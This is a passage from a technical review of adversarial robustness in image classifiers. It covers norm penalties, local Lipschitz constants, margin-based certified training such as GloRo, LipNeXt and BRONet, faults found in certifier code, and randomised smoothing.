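Their explanation is that weight decay changes the direction of w, not that small weights are safe in themselves. A linear score equals the length of w times the signed distance to the decision boundary, so this length acts like the temperature in Béthune and colleagues' experiments. When weight decay keeps the length small, even points well on the correct side of the boundary still contribute to the loss, and w turns towards the difference between the two class averages. The classifier then relies less on pixels near the edge of the picture, which carry little information but an attacker can still change.

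The gain was smaller for deep networks. Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. For changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, and by 6.8 points at most. Beyond 16/255, the network without weight decay did slightly better, but by then accuracy was only about 15%. They had trained both versions partly on adversarial examples, so the comparison shows only what weight decay adds to adversarial training.

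Galloway, Tanay and Taylor also swapped randomly chosen pixels. With 26% of the pixels swapped, the small network with weight decay classified 63.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 31.7% for a much larger adversarially trained network. Random swapping is a weak attack because it does not search for the most damaging changes, and the two networks differed in far more than weight decay.

Galloway and colleagues later found a much larger effect in their 2019 study of batch normalisation. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels and trained networks with two hidden layers. They then attacked the networks with 100 gradient steps, allowing each pixel to change by 0.1 standard deviations.

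| Network | Accuracy without weight decay | Accuracy with weight decay | Under attack without weight decay | Under attack with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 98.2% | 97.6% | 53.2% | 87.9% |
| Batch normalisation in one hidden layer | 98.2% | 96.2% | 8.6% | 66.2% |

These are the strongest results in favour of a norm penalty, and the use of a single-step attack cannot explain them. Weight decay helped even the batch-normalised network, probably because only one of its hidden layers was normalised and the penalty could still control the score's scale through the output layer. The figures with weight decay were almost the same for digits enlarged to 84 × 84 pixels.

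However, the task was much easier than CIFAR-10. A change of 0.1 standard deviations is only about 0.03 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, while attacks on MNIST commonly allow 0.1 or more. The results show that weight decay can move a shallow network's decision boundary a useful distance from simple, well-separated data. They do not contradict the near-zero accuracy that Liang and Huang found at 4/255 for deeper networks on more varied images.

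### Robust networks can have large norms

Liang and Huang also trained robust versions of the same four architectures using standard adversarial training; adversarial logit pairing, which encourages similar scores for a picture and its altered version; and TRADES, which penalises the difference between the two predictions. The maximum norms of the layers were about as large as in ordinary networks and sometimes much larger, especially in SENet-18. Robustness at 8/255 therefore does not require smaller layer norms than ordinary training produces.

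The comparison is weaker evidence about how strongly these networks amplify their inputs, because the weights alone do not determine the gain of a layer followed by batch normalisation. Liang and Huang also used a learning rate ten times as high for adversarial training as for the penalty experiments, and the learning rate can affect the size of the weights.

They give a theoretical reason why even the Lipschitz constant of a robust network may be large. Suppose all images lie in a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the classes are far enough apart. A continuous network can classify every image robustly and also take two different values in two separate boxes outside the cube. As these boxes move closer together, the slope between them grows without limit, but no image is affected. (Their network with large norms and a zero Lipschitz constant shows that norms can also be large without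 any steep slope.)

Liang and Huang conclude that robustness depends on the local Lipschitz constants around the images. They suggest that a norm penalty leaves the network fewer ways to fit the data, so it needs steeper slopes near some images to stay accurate. This fits the fall in robust accuracy under strong penalties, but it is a conjecture, because their experiments measured layer norms and accuracy, not local constants or score margins. A penalty that shrank the margins more than the slopes would also reduce robustness, even if every local constant fell.

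### The classes in image datasets are well separated

The conjecture assumes that the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and stable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel.

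| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training data | Smallest distance from test to training data | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

A handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images were left out of the last two datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212, or about 54/255, apart. A classifier could therefore in principle give each of these images a robust radius of 27/255, more than three times the usual attack size of 8/255.

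Yang and colleagues construct such a classifier for any data whose classes are at least 2r apart. Its score depends only on the distances from the input to each class, much like the signed distance that Béthune and colleagues used, and it certifies a radius of r at every data point. Robustness and accuracy are therefore compatible on these data, contrary to suggestions at the time that a trade-off might be inevitable.

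The construction requires knowing every point in each class, including those outside the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that the existence of a robust classifier does not mean training can find one. The paper describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can always learn a perfectly accurate linear classifier. The sign of a single coordinate is enough for perfect accuracy, but this does not make the robust classifier learnable.

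### Local constants do not determine robustness on their own

Yang and colleagues also measured local Lipschitz constants for networks trained with several methods. Around each test image, they used a gradient search to look for the altered image with the largest ratio of output change to pixel change, then averaged these ratios over the test set. The search may miss the largest ratio, so the averages are lower bounds. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, although a second attack led to similar conclusions.

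Gradient regularisation, one of the methods compared, penalises the slope of the loss at the training images. It is more direct than a norm penalty because it acts on the whole network's sensitivity near the data. Locally linear regularisation penalises departures from a straight-line approximation around those images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: local constant | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | Restricted ImageNet: local constant | Restricted ImageNet: accuracy under attack |
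|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, weak penalty | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

Gradient regularisation reduced the local Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 15, almost to the level of adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was only half that of adversarial training. Ordinary accuracy explains little of this gap, since it was 80.7% with gradient regularisation and 83.5% with adversarial training. On Restricted ImageNet, the weaker version of TRADES had a local constant more than twice that of gradient regularisation, but its robust accuracy was 18 points higher.

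Yang and colleagues emphasise that, overall, the most robust methods also tend to have the smallest local Lipschitz constants. The exceptions are to be expected, because robustness depends on the ratio of score margin to Lipschitz constant, so local constants are comparable only between networks with similar margins. An average over the test set can also hide many images with steep slopes.

Even within one training method, a network with a smaller Lipschitz constant can be less robust. On MNIST, strengthening the TRADES penalty on a small network reduced its local Lipschitz constant from 7.8 to 2.9, but accuracy under attack fell from 96.7% to 93.7%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 99.0% to 97.5%, so the network had become smoother partly by fitting the digits less well.

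On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images, so most of the stability did not carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues reduced this gap with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Combined with the strong TRADES penalty, dropout raised robust accuracy on the test images from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered the local Lipschitz constant from 13.1 to 8.1. With standard adversarial training, dropout reduced the gap but did not improve robust accuracy on the test images.

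These measurements support Liang and Huang's emphasis on behaviour near the data, but not their account of why norm penalties fail, because Yang and colleagues did not study networks trained with such penalties. Testing that account would require measuring the score margins and local Lipschitz constants of the same network as the penalty increases.

### Spectral-norm optimisers and adversarial training

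More recent work limits the size of each weight update. Muon, the optimiser Newhouse and colleagues used for their transformers, does this by replacing the accumulated gradient of a weight matrix with a nearly orthogonal matrix. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes adversarial training more effective.

As in the transformer experiments, weight decay of strength λ keeps each layer's spectral norm below roughly 1/λ, unless it starts higher. Yan and colleagues used a λ of 0.0005 in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which gives a ceiling of about 2,000 per layer. Ten layers at that ceiling would have a layer-wise bound of about 10³³, far too large for a useful certificate. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is not a tight guarantee. They also say that Muon does not necessarily produce smaller weight norms than stochastic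 gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for adversarial training.

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training against changes of 8/255 per pixel. The figures come from the best version of each network saved during training.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
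| Vision transformer, base size | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| Vision transformer, large size | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

Muon always beat AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but it beat SGD only on the two wide convolutional networks. Its advantage over AdamW on transformers is partly due to AdamW failing to train them properly. Every network in the comparison was trained on adversarial examples, so the results do not show what Muon's limit on updates would achieve without adversarial training.

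The gains on wide networks did not extend to a larger dataset. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a mixture of attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. Under the per-pixel attack, accuracy was 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. They think Muon needs more careful tuning at this scale, since it required a much lower learning rate than SGD.

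## When a known Lipschitz constant does guarantee stable decisions

The fragile networks in the earlier examples have small weights or small Lipschitz constants, but wherever a short perturbation makes them fail, their score margin is small relative to the constant. A large ratio of margin to constant would rule out such a failure. Training a network for large margins relative to a known upper bound on the constant therefore gives a proof of stability that no later attack can overturn. The proof's usefulness depends on how large those margins are on new inputs.

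### The certificate for several classes

For a network with several classes and a Lipschitz constant of at most L, let M(x) be the score margin at x. No perturbation shorter than

M(x) / (√2 · L)

can then change the decision. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this by working out the fastest way to close the gap. If a perturbation of length r lowers the top score by a and raises a competitor by b, then a² + b² ≤ (Lr)², so a + b is at most √2 · Lr. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, the margin is 0.2 and the certified radius is 0.141, or 36/255.

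*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the factor √2 with 2^((p−1)/p) for other ℓp norms. The factor equals 2 for the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any coordinate. The constant L must refer to the same norm as the factor.

A second version of the certificate applies to pairs of classes. If the network up to its last layer has Lipschitz constant L′, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows of the last weight matrix for two classes, the gap between their scores changes at a rate of at most L′ · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. For the rows (3, 4) and (3, 3), the difference has length 1. In its place, the general formula would use √2 times the spectral norm of the matrix, which is about 9.25. The pairwise version is tighter because anything the two rows share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

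### Training that enlarges the margin

Lipschitz-margin training includes the certificate's margin requirement in the loss. Each training step computes the scores and estimates the layer-wise bound L from the current weights. It then adds √2 · c · L, where c is the desired radius, to every score except that of the correct class, and calculates the ordinary loss from the altered scores. With c = 0.5 and L = 2, the added amount is 1.41. If the correct class scores 3 and a competitor scores 2, the competitor's score becomes 3.41 and the example counts as misclassified.

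The network can overcome the handicap by raising the margin or lowering L, and the gradient acts on both. Shrinking all the scores does not correct such a mistake, because the margin and the handicap shrink by the same factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that c cannot be arbitrarily large, because a network with constant output eventually becomes the best solution.

The first test of Lipschitz-margin training used a small network for 28 × 28 pictures. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, although the attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97. Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation that had defeated the ordinary network. The certificates also became much tighter, with the attack's perturbations falling from about 80 times the certified radius to 1.72 times. Most of the original gap came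 from the layer-wise bound, which the new loss penalises directly.

A second experiment compared the method with norm penalties on a 16-layer network that classifies photographs of house numbers. The table shows accuracy under an iterative attack with perturbations of the stated Euclidean length.

| Training method | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
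| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The three norm-based methods give almost identical results, and the one that rewards a margin does far better. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because their method enlarges the margins and includes the batch-normalisation layers in its estimate of L. Those layers can otherwise cancel a penalty on the weights. However, the guarantee on this larger network was weak. The median certified radius was just above 0.029, although more than half of the pictures withstood the attack at 0.5.

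Later losses refine the same idea. The hinge loss is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M),

where M is now the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and ε is the target radius. The loss is zero once the certificate reaches ε. Until then it pushes with constant force, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy can fade while the margin is still too small. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset from the correct score before applying cross-entropy. With an offset of √2 · L · ε, this is the same as Lipschitz-margin training, because cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores.

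GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, turns certification into classification. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the network gets an extra class that means "abstain", with the score

(second-highest score) + √2 · L · ε.

The extra class has the highest score exactly when the margin is too small to certify ε. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, scores of 2.0 and 1.9 give an abstention score of 2.1, so the network abstains. Scores of 2.0 and 1.5 give an abstention score of 1.7, so the network chooses the top class and the decision is certified. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one. A refinement called EMMA adjusts the offset for each competing class, so that training enforces the large radius mainly against the class whose score is close to the top score.

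A loss can also demand too much margin at points that already have enough. One earlier method subtracts a multiple of the margin from cross-entropy, which rewards growth without limit. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, instead use

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all scores by the temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss at points with large margins. With β = 2, a point with p = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its loss and a point with p = 0.9 keeps a hundredth, so training concentrates on the points that still need a larger margin.

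On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. The unlimited reward reached 0.275, with a wider spread between points. On ImageNet, changing only the loss of an earlier 1-Lipschitz network raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. These gains are modest compared with the gain from replacing a norm penalty with any loss that takes the margin into account.

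### Current certified accuracies

Lai and colleagues combined their loss with exactly orthogonal layers in a network called BRONet. Each layer's weight matrix is I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses vectors in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. It therefore preserves lengths whenever V's columns are linearly independent, without an iterative approximation.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters, using an optimiser that moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. Convolutions are harder to constrain. The paper proves that, assuming the image wraps around at its edges, a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix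 channels. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels, which also preserves lengths.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images and certified robust accuracy at several Euclidean radii. "Generated" means training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Network and data | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% | – |
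| BRONet, CIFAR-10, generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| BRONet, ImageNet, generated | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% | – |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

The two LipNeXt results on ImageNet come from separately trained networks, so no single network achieves both. Training for the larger radius lowers ordinary accuracy by 16 points. At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4%, 8 points above that of an earlier 1-Lipschitz network. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt beats BRONet by only half a point despite having more than twenty times as many parameters, though generated images helped BRONet. In a separate test on 400 ImageNet classes, widening the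 network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

### What the radii mean and why many inputs remain uncertified

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, but it is too short to change every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by one step. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a radius of 1 allows all of them to change at once by only about two thirds of a step.

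Many inputs still have no certificate at these radii, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 determines the margin needed for each radius but does not ensure that the network reaches it. Radii of 36/255, 108/255 and 1 require margins of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.41. The best CIFAR-10 network in the table misclassifies 7.3% of the test images. It classifies 11% correctly but with a margin below 0.2, and 37% correctly but with a margin below 0.6.

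Some margins are small because the decision boundary is close, and others because the score falls more slowly on the way to the boundary than the constant allows. In the second case, the decision is more stable than the certificate shows. In Béthune and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at τ = 1, better certificates could have raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by at most five points, because the network failed under attack on the rest of the uncertified pictures.

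Lai and colleagues attribute the small margins to limited capacity. They argue that functions with a small Lipschitz constant L cannot fit random labels well, and therefore cannot reach large margins on every point of a large data set. Their upper bound on how well such functions fit random labels is L times the average norm of the images, divided by the required margin. For L = 1, an average norm of 30 and a margin of 0.2, the bound is 150. The quantity it limits can never exceed 1, so the bound does not show that these margins cannot be reached.

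Results on the training data count against the capacity explanation. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes without data augmentation. One network reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training pictures even at radius 1, so it had enough capacity to put its boundary far from almost all of them. These large margins did not carry over to the test pictures, where its certified robust accuracy was far lower.

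### More data helps roughly logarithmically

Prach and Lampert then trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, making more passes over the smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at 36/255. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the data size looked S-shaped. It started near chance, rose roughly in a straight line, and flattened towards 100%. More computation on the same data helped much less.

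Generated images fit this pattern only loosely. Adding four million of them to the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images raised an earlier network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1%. This doubled the training set more than six times, so a gain of five points per doubling would have taken accuracy past 100%. Either the gain per doubling was already shrinking, or generated images improve accuracy less than real ones.

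Prach and Lampert also prove that the number of training examples a robust classifier needs can grow exponentially with the number of input coordinates. In their family of problems, the sign of one coordinate determines the label, but that coordinate is so small that an attacker can easily erase it. Every other coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these. A robust classifier has to learn this rule, but the training data give the labels only for the combinations they contain. With 23 coordinates in total, there are about 4.2 million combinations, so a classifier trained on 50,000 examples can do no better than chance on almost 99% of new inputs once the small coordinate is erased.

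CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in pixel space by how much the pictures vary along them and removed the top 512. The remaining directions contain about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them classified about 85% of the test pictures correctly. A classifier that must tolerate perturbations can make little use of such small differences. The 16 most variable directions contain 72% of the variance, and a 1-Lipschitz network could fit the training pictures robustly using only these, but even an ordinary network reached only 43% accuracy on the test pictures. A robust classifier therefore has to learn from features that generalise less easily, which helps explain why it needs more data.

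### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, and in deployment there are no labels to check the decision against. The certificate also covers only changes measured in one norm, and a slight rotation or change of lighting usually alters an image by much more than any radius in the table.

Certified accuracy describes only the inputs tested. If L is a global constant, the formula applies to any input, so a deployed network can compute a certificate for each picture it receives. But pictures from another source may have smaller margins, so a smaller share of them may get a useful certificate. If someone altered a picture before the network received it, and the alteration is smaller than the radius certified for the altered picture, the original lies within that radius and would have received the same decision.

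### When the certifier itself is wrong

The guarantee also requires a correct value of L, and software may compute it incorrectly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the published code for GloRo. To exploit the first, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's decisions and its true constant essentially unchanged, but the code computed a far smaller constant. It therefore counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of them.

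Because of the second fault, the code certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though the margin there is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output. The third fault was in rounding, which reduced the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights to exactly zero.

A more general problem is that many training procedures estimate spectral norms with the power method, which can underestimate them. The method takes a vector u of length 1 and reports ‖Wu‖, which can never exceed the true norm. For the matrix with singular values 4 and 1.25 and the starting vector (0.6, 0.8), the first estimate is 2.6 and the next is 3.97, while the true norm is 4. Stopping early therefore gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. This does little harm during training, but it invalidates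 a proof that relies on the constant. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 1% too low, the certified radius comes out about 10% too large.

Gram iteration, which Brau and colleagues recommend, approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm and is 4.19 for the same matrix. Computing this quantity for WᵀW and taking the square root gives 4.01, and repeating the step tightens the bound further. Stopping early overestimates the norm, so the certificate is smaller than necessary but still valid.

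Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that computes sound bounds in exact fractions, and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny, though the proof does not cover some rounding issues. Numerical error can affect networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz too. Lai and colleagues note that some supposedly orthogonal layers rely on truncated series, so their Lipschitz constant may slightly exceed 1. LipNeXt also approximates its matrix updates, restores orthogonality once per pass through the data, and trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its constant holds depends on the arithmetic of the whole computation.

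### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Adversarial training yields networks that resist strong attacks but provides no certificate, because the perturbations that its own attack finds may not be the worst ones. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. This is not comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%, which is the share of pictures proved to withstand any Euclidean perturbation up to 36/255. The 74% is the share that withstood the attacks tried, and those attacks were limited by the change to each pixel, which allows a total Euclidean change much larger than 36/255.

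Randomised smoothing does give certificates, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it alongside Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for Euclidean perturbations. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the underlying network chooses most often. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

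(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

This radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over the noise makes Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, Lipschitz with constant 1/σ for any underlying network, so the difference between two such scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so a small perturbation may still fool the underlying network when it classifies the image without noise.

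Smoothing needs no bound on the underlying network's weights, but it has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Hu and colleagues say this takes thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations per image and leaves a chance, typically less than 0.1%, that a certificate is false. A Lipschitz network needs one evaluation, and its certificate is guaranteed to hold if the constant is correct.

The difference in computing time matters most when a network makes many decisions at once, as in segmentation, where it assigns a class to every pixel. Massena and colleagues calculate how many of these decisions a perturbation of length ε can change. It can change the classes of several pixels only if the squares of their certified radii add up to no more than ε². If every pixel has a certified radius of 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.5 can change at most 25 of them. The method certified street scenes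 of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in under a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.
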